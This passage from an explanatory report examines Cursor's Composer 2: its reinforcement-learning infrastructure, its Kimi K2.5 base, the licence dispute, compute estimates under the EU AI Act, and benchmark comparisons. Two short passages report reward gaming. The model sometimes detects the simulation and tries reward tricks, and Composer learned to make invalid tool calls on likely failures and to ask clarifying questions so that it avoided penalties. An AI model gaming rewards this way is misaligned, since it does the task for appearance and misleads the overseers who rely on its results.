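Pretraining uses one large group of chips for one job. RL also needs chips that run the model to produce rollouts, and ordinary servers for the simulated sessions. If training and rollouts took turns, about half the capacity would always be idle, so Cursor runs them at the same time. The trainer uses rollouts as they arrive and sends out new weights after each step. A session may therefore begin with one version of the model and end with another, which leaves some of the data slightly out of date. Dzhulgakov estimated that this reduces learning by perhaps a few percent, a much smaller loss than idle chips would cause.

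Fireworks AI ran the model for the rollouts. Training had to stay in one cluster with fast connections between its chips, but the rollouts could run elsewhere. Cassano said very large single clusters are hard to find, so Cursor spread the rollouts over up to four smaller ones at a time, in the United States and Europe. When few customers were using Composer 1.5, Cursor borrowed some of the chips that served it.

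All these clusters needed the new weights quickly. A complete copy is about a terabyte, and a training step took 5 to 15 minutes, according to Dzhulgakov. *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, by Fireworks AI, explains how the company avoided sending the whole model every time. RL changes most weights so little that the change disappears when the software rounds them to 16 bits. More than 98 percent of the rounded weights stay identical from one version to the next, so Fireworks only had to send the rest. In the company's sample setup, an average update was 20.3 gibibytes instead of 1,024.

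Fireworks AI sells this service, but *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found the same pattern in several models. More than 98 percent of the weights were the same even between versions eight steps apart.

The length of a step also gives a rough estimate of how long the RL took. If the "s515" in the model name that Fynn intercepted is the training step, and if the count covers the whole run, the RL had taken about two to five and a half days by that step. This estimate leaves out continued pretraining, failed experiments and the months it must have taken to build the system.

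K2.5's mixture-of-experts design created another difficulty. The software that runs the model and the software that trains it add the same numbers in different orders. Because computers round after each addition, the totals can differ in the last digits. This is usually harmless, but K2.5 uses only the eight highest-scoring experts for each token. When two experts are almost tied for eighth place, a rounding difference can change which one is used, and the trainer may then adjust an expert that contributed nothing to the attempt.

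*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this is in a smaller Qwen model. About 10 percent of the routing decisions differed between the two programs, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The paper's remedy is to record which experts the model used during the rollout and make the trainer use the same ones. The trainer still calculates the experts' scores itself, so the router can keep learning. The remedy halved the mismatch between the two programs' probabilities, bringing it close to that of a comparable model without experts.

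Cursor adopted the remedy and refined it so that the trainer picks another expert when its own scores make the recorded one look implausible. Other numerical details mattered just as much. To save time, Cursor did part of the calculation with four-bit numbers. When it used a faster, approximate form of division to convert values to this format, training broke down after about a hundred steps.

### Simulated computers and real users

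Each rollout needs its own computer because the model installs programs, runs commands and sometimes breaks things. Cursor built a platform called Anyrun that gives every session a separate virtual machine with a full set of development tools and a browser. Each Anyrun cluster can start more than 500 machines a second and manage hundreds of thousands of them. The machines use a copy of Cursor's servers, so the tools respond as they do in the product. According to Cassano, the model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulation, and then tries tricks that would earn a better reward there. A closer copy of the real product makes this less likely.

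Cursor built its simulated environments itself rather than buying them from specialized suppliers. Cassano pointed out that GitHub, the largest public collection of software projects, offers plenty of material. However, a downloaded project rarely runs right away. *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall* describes how Composer 1.5 prepared projects for its successor. One agent read the project and proposed ten commands that should work after setup, with the expected output. A second agent received three of these commands and tried to make them run, inventing missing files or database tables if necessary. After five failures, Cursor discarded the project. A company without an earlier model of its own could probably use another capable coding agent for this, so Cursor's head start here is modest.

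Cursor's users are a greater advantage. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor also trains on actual use. It collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current model, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

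A model trained on real use can still exploit flaws in the reward. Cursor at first discarded sessions with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the bad reward. Later it began to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Engineers found both problems and changed the reward. Training on real use also cannot replace the simulated sessions because, as Cassano noted, people will not give feedback on a model that is too poor to use.

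### What another company would need

Cursor has published the order of the steps but left out the training text, most of the reward and many of the settings needed to repeat them. A company could fill in some of this from other sources. Dr. GRPO is public, Fireworks AI rents out the infrastructure for rollouts, and *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training framework, includes the replay of expert choices as an option.

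Chips and staff are a bigger obstacle. Cassano said Cursor had tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and described this as little compared with the millions at the large labs. It is still far more than most software companies have. The technical report lists 54 contributors, not counting the engineers at Fireworks AI. Training a smaller model for a narrower purpose would take fewer chips and people, but someone would still have to write the tasks, design the rewards and notice when the model cheats.

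Cassano and Dzhulgakov, whose employer sells the service, both think that companies with heavy AI use and a product of their own should train models this way. Cassano said Cursor started with someone else's model to save time, because learning to pretrain first would have delayed a useful product for a very long time. Once Cursor had the system, it could reuse it, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 followed the same recipe. A newcomer would have to build that system first, and would need many users to collect the feedback that Cursor already gets every day.

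## Whose model Composer 2 is

Moonshot trained the weights that Cursor started from, and Cursor then spent heavily on training them further. Whose model the result is depends on what it means for one model to be "built on" another. VentureBeat used the phrase very broadly, arguing that the whole industry builds on other people's foundations, since even OpenAI's models depend on decades of academic research. In that sense, every model is built on others. Five narrower senses are more useful:

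- Inherited weights: the new model's training began with the old model's weights.
- Share of compute: part of all the computation behind the new model went into the old one.
- Share of ability: part of what the new model can do comes from the old one.
- Legal right: the new model's developer needs the old one's permission, or owes it something in return.
- Public credit: the new model's developer names the old model.

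The people arguing about Composer 2 in March 2026 often meant different things. Yulun Du of Moonshot asked about a licence, users on X mocked the lack of credit, and Lee Robinson of Cursor replied with a figure about compute.

### Inherited weights

Composer 2 is built on K2.5 in this sense without qualification. Cursor kept K2.5's architecture and tokenizer and, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, updated all the parameters during RL. (Methods that need fewer computing resources freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones.) The only new parts Cursor describes are the layers that make the model faster. Cursor has not published Composer 2's weights, so nobody outside the company can measure how far they have moved from K2.5's.

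Cursor also benefited from Moonshot's work after pretraining. Moonshot released K2.5 only after fine-tuning and RL, so the model could already use tools and fix bugs when Cursor received it. According to *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot generated candidate answers for the fine-tuning with Kimi K2, K2 Thinking and several in-house models. Composer 2 therefore learned indirectly from those models too.

K2.5 also inherited some of its weights. Its image encoder began as a version of Google's SigLIP with about 400 million parameters, or 0.04 percent of K2.5's total. Few people would call K2.5 a Google model for that reason, so whose model something is depends partly on how much of it was inherited.

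### The share of compute

Robinson's figure was an attempt to state that amount. If a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training, Cursor used three times as much compute as the base took.

Press reports differ on what the quarter refers to. VentureBeat and Tessl's *With Composer 2 Cursor targets longer coding tasks with lower pricing* both report that Robinson was talking about compute, while The Decoder wrote that a quarter of the pretraining came from the base. The Decoder's version is hard to believe because Cursor would have had to continue the pretraining for at least 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as Moonshot used to turn K2 into K2.5. Cassano called the amount only "almost" pretraining scale.

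Robinson gave no absolute numbers, but Moonshot has published enough to estimate the base's compute. The European Commission (2025) includes the usual rule of thumb in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The result is in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

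The rule is meant for models that use all their parameters for every token. K2.5 uses only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion, so using the total would make the estimate more than 30 times too high. For the 15 trillion tokens that turned K2 into K2.5, the estimate is 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

It is unclear whether Robinson's "base" includes the earlier pretraining of Kimi K2. It should if the aim is to measure how much computation Composer 2 inherited, because K2.5 also depends on those 15 trillion tokens. The last column of the table depends on Robinson's ratio being correct.

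| What counts as the base | Tokens | Base (FLOP) | Cursor's own training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the step from K2 to K2.5 | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
| The pretraining of K2 as well | 30 trillion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 17.3 × 10²⁴ |

The estimate for the base is somewhat too low. It leaves out a final training phase on long documents, which added about 700 billion tokens, and the separate training of the image encoder, which Moonshot says took very little compute. It also leaves out the compute used to relate each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The largest omission is probably Moonshot's own RL, for which it has published no total.

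RL also makes Cursor's share of the compute ambiguous, because the model has to generate attempts before it can be trained on them, and that work may or may not be counted. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that, with well-optimized software, generating the attempts should take about a third as many chips as the training. If Robinson counted the attempts but compared Cursor's total with Moonshot's pretraining alone, a quarter understates the base's share.

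Robinson's claim is physically possible, though nobody outside Cursor can check the figure. In one of its worked examples, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second and that training achieves half of that. At this rate, 20,000 H100s would need about 10 days for the smaller of the two amounts in the last column and 20 days for the larger. Cassano said Cursor had tens of thousands of chips, and the company trained on a newer and faster type. Even if Cursor's training was only half as efficient as in the example, it would have fitted into the 51 days between the releases of K2.5 and Composer 2.

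If the figure is right, starting from K2.5 saved Cursor a quarter of the compute it would have needed to train Composer 2 from scratch, assuming its own base took as much compute as K2.5. That is a smaller saving than the word "shortcut" suggests, but Cursor also avoided the failed experiments that go into developing a good base model and the time needed to learn pretraining.

### Why compute does not measure ability

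Robinson's figure does not mean that three quarters of Composer 2 is Cursor's work, because equal amounts of compute do not improve the model equally. During continued pretraining, the loss on Cursor's private code fell log-linearly with compute, so each doubling of compute lowered the loss by the same amount.

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of compute adds one point of ability. A base model's compute doubles about ten times between a thousandth of its eventual total and the full amount, which adds ten points. Quadrupling the compute after that adds only two more. The base would then account for a quarter of the compute and five sixths of the points.

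Cursor's share of the model's ability could also be larger than its share of the compute. On the tasks Cursor cares about, RL may achieve more per unit of compute than pretraining does. The example shows only that the share of ability cannot be inferred from the share of compute.

For Composer 1.5, its previous model, Cursor used 20 times as much RL compute as for Composer 1, according to *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2*. Composer 1.5's further training took more compute than the pretraining of its base model. By Robinson's measure, more than half of Composer 1.5 was therefore Cursor's own, yet it scored only 6.2 points higher than Composer 1 on Cursor's benchmark (44.2 versus 38.0). Because the measure counts compute, wasteful training increases a company's share even if it doesn't improve the model.

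Comparing scores does not give a clear share either, because K2.5 alone scored anywhere from 59 to 99 percent as high as Composer 2, depending on the benchmark and who ran it. RL also needs some successful attempts to learn from, so the same RL on a much weaker base might have achieved almost nothing. Without the RL, K2.5 would have remained a general model not trained to use Cursor's tools. Because the base and the RL depended on each other, there is no single correct way to divide the result between them.

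### A European test for a new model

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to document it and publish a summary of its training data, among other things. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risks. The Commission's indicative threshold for a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

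By Robinson's figure, Cursor used three times the original compute, or nine times the threshold. For ordinary models, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the weights, which would seem to exclude the attempts generated during RL. But Cursor would exceed the threshold even if only an eighth of its compute counted. If Robinson left out K2's pretraining and the Commission included it, Cursor would still have used one and a half times the original compute.

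If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, a fixed threshold applies instead, which is a third of 10²³ FLOP for most models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for the most powerful ones. Both estimates of Cursor's own training compute are above the higher threshold.

When the Commission wrote the guidelines in 2025, it expected few modifications to reach the threshold. Composer 2 appears to reach it, so the Commission would count it as a separate model with Cursor as its provider. Cursor's duties would cover only the changes it made and the data it added, not what Moonshot did.

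Cursor could object that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model. The Commission presumes that a language model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose, but allows exceptions for models that lack generality. Aman Sanger's remark to Bloomberg that Composer 2 "won't be able to write poems" would support such an exception. The remark would be weaker evidence if the model can still write poems, which is plausible given how much general text K2.5 was trained on.

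The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP are among the most advanced, and their providers have to notify the Commission and assess the risks. The compute used to train inherited weights also counts toward this threshold. By the estimates above, K2.5 alone is below it, at least before Moonshot's RL, while Composer 2 comes to between 1.4 and 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cursor may therefore have crossed a threshold that Moonshot had not. A provider can still contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the compute suggests.

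According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, every case needs its own assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The guidelines also apply only to that Act, so a company can be the provider of a new model under it and still have obligations to the owner of the original model.

### The Kimi K2.5 licence

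What Cursor owed Moonshot depends first on the licence. Moonshot AI took the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material free of charge, and added one paragraph. Willison (2026) recalls in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the paragraph first appeared with Kimi K2 in July 2025. Moonshot wrote a different licence for K3. A Hacker News commenter copied the K2.5 version of the paragraph into the discussion *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model* when the model came out.

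The paragraph applies to commercial products that use the model "or any derivative works thereof" and have more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. These products must "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5' on the user interface".

Cursor had about a million daily users, which was probably far below the first limit, but exceeding either limit is enough to trigger the condition. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* put Cursor's revenue at around $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the revenue limit. That limit applies to the product that uses the model, which is the editor. Cursor might argue that only revenue from Composer 2 should count, but Composer 2 would only have to account for 12 percent of the company's revenue to reach the limit. The limit is on revenue rather than profit, so the condition applies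 even though, according to The Decoder, Cursor was losing money on its consumer subscriptions.

Composer 2's interface did not mention Kimi at launch. If the public licence was the only agreement, Cursor very probably breached it, and later naming K2.5 in a technical report would not have fixed this, because the name has to appear in the product. The main legal doubt is whether a model with retrained weights is a "derivative work". The term comes from copyright law, and it is unsettled how far, if at all, copyright protects weights. But Moonshot clearly meant the licence to cover such models, and a model that starts from K2.5's weights is about as clear an example as there could be.

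Du had accused Cursor of ignoring the licence and paying no fees. The published licence supports only the first accusation, since it requires no payment, whatever the company's size. King of Computer Media's *Embarrassing! Cursor’s self-developed programming model Composer 2 was caught* (2026), from a Taiwanese technology site, says that K2.5 is not a free open-source model, which is wrong if "free" means free of charge. Du may have been thinking of a separate agreement that large companies could buy to avoid the naming condition, but this is a guess.

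The condition still matters commercially. Moonshot gives the weights away, so having its name displayed is the only benefit it is sure to get from a large company that uses them. Its name in an American product with a million daily users would have been excellent advertising.

It is debatable whether a licence with such a condition still counts as open source. For the AI Act's open-source exemptions, the Commission accepts conditions that ensure attribution but rejects restrictions that begin at a certain number of users. Moonshot's condition requires attribution only above a certain size, so it has features of both. Cursor could have avoided the question by choosing GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu released under an ordinary MIT licence with no size limits. GLM-5 did better than K2.5 in Cursor's published tests of the finished models, but Cursor chose its base using other tests, including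 how well each model predicted Cursor's own code.

### Fireworks AI and the money

Moonshot said in an official post on 20 March, which Willison reproduced, that Cursor accessed K2.5 through Fireworks AI as part of an "authorized commercial partnership". This affects whether Cursor breached the licence, because the owner of a work can give one company different terms from those it offers everyone else. If the partnership included permission to leave out the name, Cursor did not breach the licence.

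The official post is better evidence of Moonshot's position than the deleted posts by Du and the two other employees, who may never have seen a sales contract.

There are also reasons to be cautious about Moonshot's post, which it wrote during a public dispute that it had an interest in ending on good terms. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* notes that Moonshot edited the post and that the original is no longer visible. King of Computer Media reported that Moonshot had also confirmed that Cursor complied with the licence, but the post as Willison reproduced it does not mention the licence.

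It is unclear who the partners were. Moonshot and Cursor may have signed a contract directly. Or Moonshot may have given Fireworks AI a commercial licence that extends to Fireworks' customers, which fits The Decoder's report that Cursor was licensed through Fireworks. "Authorized" may also mean only that the public licence allows commercial use, in which case the naming condition still applied. The date and price of any agreement are not public, and it is unknown whether it covers later models such as Composer 2.5.

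Moonshot's description of the access is also incomplete. Fireworks only ran the model, while Cursor did the training itself and so had its own copy of K2.5's weights. Cursor therefore needed the right to modify the weights, which an agreement covering only the use of a hosted model would not have given it. The public licence grants that right and includes the naming condition.

Fireworks provided engineering help as well as rented chips. Dmytro Dzhulgakov spent several months at Cursor working on the training infrastructure. Cassano said Cursor would otherwise have had to build its own system for running the model, which would have taken engineers away from improving the training itself.

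Customers pay Cursor, and Cursor is a commercial customer of Fireworks AI, though neither company has published the price. There is no public evidence that either company passed any of this money on to Moonshot. The public licence did not require them to, although a private contract might have. Moonshot may therefore have earned a share of the revenue, a fixed fee or nothing from Composer 2, one of the best-known products based on its work.

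Whether Moonshot was paid matters for the claim that Composer 2 is a Chinese success. K2.5 was a technical success for Moonshot either way, but if Moonshot received nothing, all the income from this use of its model went to two American companies.

### "Self-developed" and "shell"

In Chinese, critics call such models "shells", while the companies call them 自研 (*ziyan*, "self-developed"). King of Computer Media used both ideas in its headline, calling Composer 2 a "self-developed" model that turned out to be K2.5 "reskinned".

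The word "shell" fits how Cursor presented the model. Cursor gave it a new name without mentioning the original, and had not named a base for the earlier Composer models either. The Decoder saw nothing wrong with fine-tuning a strong open model and objected only to selling it under one's own brand without disclosing its origin.

"Shell" is misleading as a description of the technology. The plainest kind of shell passes each request to another company's unchanged model, so if Composer 2 were one, replacing it with K2.5 would make no difference. But the two models behave differently, and Cursor needed a large training system to achieve this. A commenter quoted by Tessl similarly wrote that people misunderstand how difficult it is to get such results with RL.

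King of Computer Media compared the case with Rakuten AI 3.0, a model of about 700 billion parameters that the Japanese company Rakuten had presented as its own. The site says the model was a repackaged DeepSeek V3 that Rakuten had done little to change. Both companies were equally silent about their bases, but if the site is right, Cursor did much more work on its model than Rakuten did, so "shell" describes Rakuten's model much better than Cursor's.

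"Self-developed", by contrast, overstates Cursor's role. It fairly describes the continued pretraining, the RL and the simulated environments, all of which Cursor designed and ran, with Fireworks' help on the RL. But it is false for the model as a whole, because most people would take it to mean that Cursor also trained the base. Robinson's figure does not change this, since even a very large amount of further training would not make Cursor the developer of the weights it started from.

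The most accurate short description of Composer 2 is "Cursor's adaptation of Kimi K2.5". Cassano described it similarly when he told Sequoia Capital that later versions would hopefully be "our own model instead of basing it off an open source base".

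## Whether Composer 2 was a frontier model

The arguments about Chinese influence and adaptation both depend on Composer 2 having been at or near the frontier in March 2026. Cursor called it "frontier-level" based on three tests, one private and two public. Composer 2 scored close behind the best models of the time and cost far less.

### What the three tests measure

CursorBench is Cursor's private test, built from requests that Cursor's own engineers made to coding agents. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), Cursor finds these requests with a tool that traces finished code back to the request that produced it. The requests are short and vague, with a median length of 390 characters, but the median reference solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests.

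In one example from the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, a developer complains that a program reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to search the server logs, ignore unrelated warnings and discover that another tool had translated the code incorrectly.

SWE-bench Multilingual consists of problems reported in public software projects written in several programming languages. A model gets the report and the code, and its fix counts if it passes the project's tests.

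Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. Each task has its own environment, a human-written solution and tests that check the result, according to *Terminal-Bench* (2026). The tasks include more than fixing bugs, and some are closer to puzzles, such as computing chess moves.

### Against the best models of March

The table gives the main scores from the technical report, in percent. Where there are two numbers, the first is from Cursor and the second is from the model's developer. For the Claude models on Terminal-Bench, Cursor took the first number from the official leaderboard instead of running the test in its own harness.

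| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (its base) | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1 | 74.8 | 64.8 / 77.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.4 | 73.8 / 76.2 | 52.1 / 59.8 |
| GLM-5 | 42.7 | 66.9 / 73.3 | 59.6 / 56.2 |

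GPT-5.4 was ahead of Composer 2 on all three tests. On Terminal-Bench, its lead was 4.8 points by Cursor's measurement and 13.4 by OpenAI's. Part of the difference between the two measurements may come from OpenAI's safety filters, which blocked five of the tasks. Cursor counted these as failures, which lowered GPT-5.4's score by up to 5.6 points.

GPT-5.3 Codex and both Claude models also scored higher than Composer 2 on SWE-bench Multilingual, although by Cursor's measurements no model led it by more than 3.1 points. Gaps this small can be due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on a related test for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Cursor reduced this problem on Terminal-Bench by averaging five runs, but that test has so few tasks that each is worth 1.1 points.

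The press paid most attention to the comparison with Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat and Wallstreetcn both said in their headlines that Composer 2 had beaten it, though VentureBeat also noted that Cursor did not claim to lead everywhere. Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, against 58.0 for Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code. However, Anthropic had reported 65.4 for Opus 4.6, which is higher than Composer 2's score.

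### How the harness changes a score

The harness gives the model its tools and instructions, controls how much of a long session it can still see, and may make it check its work before finishing. The same model can therefore score very differently in two harnesses. According to qepo17.pages.dev's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a note on the official leaderboard, Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0 percent in Claude Code, the lowest of the six harnesses listed, to 81.8 percent in ForgeCode. Wizwand's *Agentic Coding on TerminalBench 2*, another copy of the leaderboard, lists Opus at 62.9 percent in Terminus 2, the benchmark makers' own harness. That is also above Composer 2's score.

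Models often do better in their own developer's harness, possibly because they trained with its tools. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety tested OpenAI's models on another set of software tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5 percent in Terminus 2, where it had only a terminal, and 54.7 percent in OpenAI's Codex. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 improved much more, from 37.4 to 52.1 percent. Composer 2 had this advantage in Cursor's tests, since it had trained in Cursor's harness.

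Benchmark scores also depend on the computing resources available during the test. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allocations of computing resources. Scores were 6 points higher with the most generous allocation than with the least generous, a larger gap than Composer 2's lead over Opus 4.6.

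The benchmark also had faults. In May, the Terminal-Bench (2026) team released a version that fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. Some had given agents too few resources to finish, and others had instructions that did not match the tests. Of the agents the team compared, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code improved the most, by 12.1 percent. Its score would be about 65 if that is a relative increase, or about 70 if it means percentage points. Composer 2 might also have improved, but the team gave no corrected score for it.

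Cursor disclosed at launch that the Anthropic scores came from Claude Code. The comparison is useful to a developer choosing between the two products, but it is poor evidence that Composer 2 was the better model.

### Composer 2 against Kimi K2.5

How much Cursor's training added depends heavily on the test, and on whose score for K2.5 one uses.

| Test | Gain over K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Gain over the score Moonshot reported |
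|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 25.3 points | no score |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 14.4 points | 10.9 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 8.6 points | 0.7 points |

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes the two models' performance on SWE-bench Multilingual as "similar". The gain measured within Cursor's harness includes any improvement from learning to use Cursor's tools. That improvement helps Cursor's customers, but a model can learn new tools without becoming better at programming.

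An unfamiliar harness doesn't hurt all models equally, however. On this test, Opus 4.6 scored only 2.0 points lower in Cursor's harness than in Anthropic's report, while K2.5 lost 7.9 points and GLM-5 lost 6.4. Cursor may have tuned its harness to the Claude models its customers had long been using. Or the open models may be worse at using unfamiliar tools, in which case Cursor's training corrected a real weakness.

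The best outside comparison of K2.5 and Composer 2 comes from the makers of Next.js, a framework for building websites, who test how well coding agents work with it. On 6 April 2026, K2.5 solved 18 percent of the tasks, while Composer 2 and Opus 4.6 each solved 57 percent. This is strong evidence that Cursor's training also helped on tasks Cursor had not chosen.

The size of the gain is less certain. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 28 tasks, a task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, and K2.5 ran in a different harness, OpenCode. When the agents had the Next.js documentation, K2.5 reached 46 percent and Composer 2 reached 71, narrowing the gap from 39 points to 25. K2.5 had apparently failed some tasks because it did not know Next.js well enough, and continued pretraining can supply that knowledge.

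### Why the gain was largest on Cursor's own test

Composer 2 had advantages on CursorBench that K2.5 lacked. Its RL tasks, like CursorBench's tasks, reflected developers' common requests and ran in Cursor's harness, so CursorBench resembles its training much more than the public tests do. Cursor also followed CursorBench scores during training, and engineers who keep checking one score tend to keep the changes that raise it, even if no test task appears in the training data.

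Cursor responds that the public tests are misleading. In its technical report, Cursor argues that SWE-bench consists mostly of isolated bug fixes, and that public tests describe their tasks in unnatural detail and ignore qualities such as readable code. The tests also draw on public projects, so the solutions can end up in the training data. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a related test, after finding that leading models could reproduce solutions from memory. Cursor also points out that the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3 on SWE-bench Verified, close to GPT-5's 74.9, although the gap was wider on broader tests.

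In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Nate Schmidt, who maintains CursorBench, similarly says it was built because public benchmark scores had stopped matching how developers received new models. One CursorBench task is just an error message followed by the word "fix".

Contamination could explain why Composer 2 scored so little above Moonshot's figure. If K2.5 had memorized some solutions, Composer 2 probably inherited them, and the test would understate its improvement. But there is no direct evidence of this for SWE-bench Multilingual, and K2.5's much lower score in Cursor's harness shows that it was not just reproducing memorized answers. The complaint that the test is too narrow is more convincing, because developers often ask for much more than a ten-line fix to a carefully described bug.

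The public tests have faults, but CursorBench is not independent. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, objects that Cursor controls the tasks, the harness and how long a model may work. Outsiders also cannot easily check the results. The research group Epoch AI lists CursorBench scores, but copies them from Cursor's leaderboard. Cursor presented the test publicly on 11 March, eight days before using it to promote Composer 2.

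A private test can leak too. On the leaderboard for a later version of its test, Cursor disclosed that Grok 4.5's training had accidentally included a copy of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage.

Still, there is little sign that Cursor designed the test to make its own models win. GPT-5.4 scored higher than Composer 2 on CursorBench, and Composer 2.5 ranked only 34th of 53 entries on the later version. The 25-point gain is good evidence that Composer 2 was much better than K2.5 at the work Cursor's engineers do when using Cursor's tools, but weaker evidence of how the two models compare on other programming work or with other tools.

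### What outsiders measured

The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Composer 2 a 48 on its Coding Agent Index, an average of three tests (*Cursor's Composer 2.5*, 2026). Composer 2 scored 64 percent on Terminal-Bench, which supports Cursor's own figure of 61.7 percent, and 69 percent on questions about existing code. But it solved only 12 percent of a selection of hard tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

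The best agents scored 65 and 66 on the index in May, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved about 47 percent of the hard tasks. These agents used models newer than Composer 2, so the gap partly reflects two months of progress. But Artificial Analysis wrote that it "wasn't clear" whether Cursor's models before Composer 2.5 had been among the leaders.

GPT-5.4 is a fairer comparison because it was already available in March. Amplifying's company profile, *Cursor*, reproduces Artificial Analysis' data from 9 June, in which Composer 2 scored 48.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 52.2 when both ran in Cursor's command-line tool. GPT-5.4 ran at medium effort, which limits how long it reasons, so it might have scored higher at full effort. An average task cost $0.07 with Composer 2 and $1.53 with GPT-5.4, about 22 times as much.

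Professional users did not necessarily prefer the models that scored highest on tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis used Claude Opus as its main coding model from November 2025 until the following spring and did not consider OpenAI's coding models of that period world class on most metrics. Yet in Cursor's figures, GPT-5.4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three tests. SemiAnalysis mentioned Composer 2 only in a list of new releases, so its account is no reason to rank Composer 2 higher than its test scores do.

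### Ability and ability for the price

"Frontier" can mean the best performance available at any price. It can also mean the Pareto frontier of performance and price, which consists of every model that no cheaper model matches or outperforms. A model can be on the Pareto frontier without having the best performance available.

Composer 2 was not at the frontier in ability. It was clearly better than Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's model from November 2025, on CursorBench and about level with it on SWE-bench Multilingual, but GPT-5.4 was ahead of it in every comparison. This suggests Composer 2 was up to about four months behind the best models on ordinary tasks. It may have been further behind on hard ones, since it scored 12 percent on the difficult part of SWE-Bench Pro. Cursor's description of the model as "frontier-level" is defensible only if the term includes models somewhat behind the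 leaders.

Composer 2 did reach the frontier of ability at a given price. In Next.js's tests, it matched Opus 4.6 at $0.028 per task, compared with $0.191 for Opus. In Cursor's own comparison on CursorBench, it cost about as much as smaller models, or large ones at low effort, but solved more tasks. The faster default version costs three times as much per token, but an average task in Artificial Analysis' tests would still cost about a seventh as much as with GPT-5.4.

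The cheapest model is always on this second frontier, however poorly it performs, so being on it is not impressive in itself. K2.5 scored 18 percent on the Next.js tasks but was on the frontier because no other model tested that day cost less. Composer 2 stood out because it was cheap and scored close to the best model.

Composer 2's low price is due in large part to K2.5, which was even cheaper in the Next.js tests, while most of the improvement on Cursor's kind of work came from Cursor's training. Tian's phrase about extreme performance at low inference costs therefore has some basis, if "extreme" means unusually good for the price. Composer 2 does not support the claim that a company can match the leading labs by adapting an open model, because its abilities fell short of the frontier.

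Composer 2.5 outperformed Composer 2 only two months later, at the same standard price. By October 2026, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 solved 87.64 percent of the corrected Terminal-Bench, which its makers have replaced with much harder versions. At the start of December, Gemini 4 Neon led Cursor's CursorBench 4.1 with 65.4 percent. Its tasks are much harder than those on which Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent in March; GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 67.2 percent on version 3.2 to 40.9 percent on version 4.1.

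## Whether American companies have an alternative to Chinese weights

Every base model that Cursor has named as a candidate for Composer 2 was Chinese. An appendix to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares Kimi K2.5 with DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-5. Cursor wrote that its candidates included these three, so it may have tried others, but it published no results for an American or European open-weight model. The comparison helps explain why Cursor preferred Kimi to other Chinese models, but it does not show how much worse a Western base would have been.

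### Three candidates, three tests

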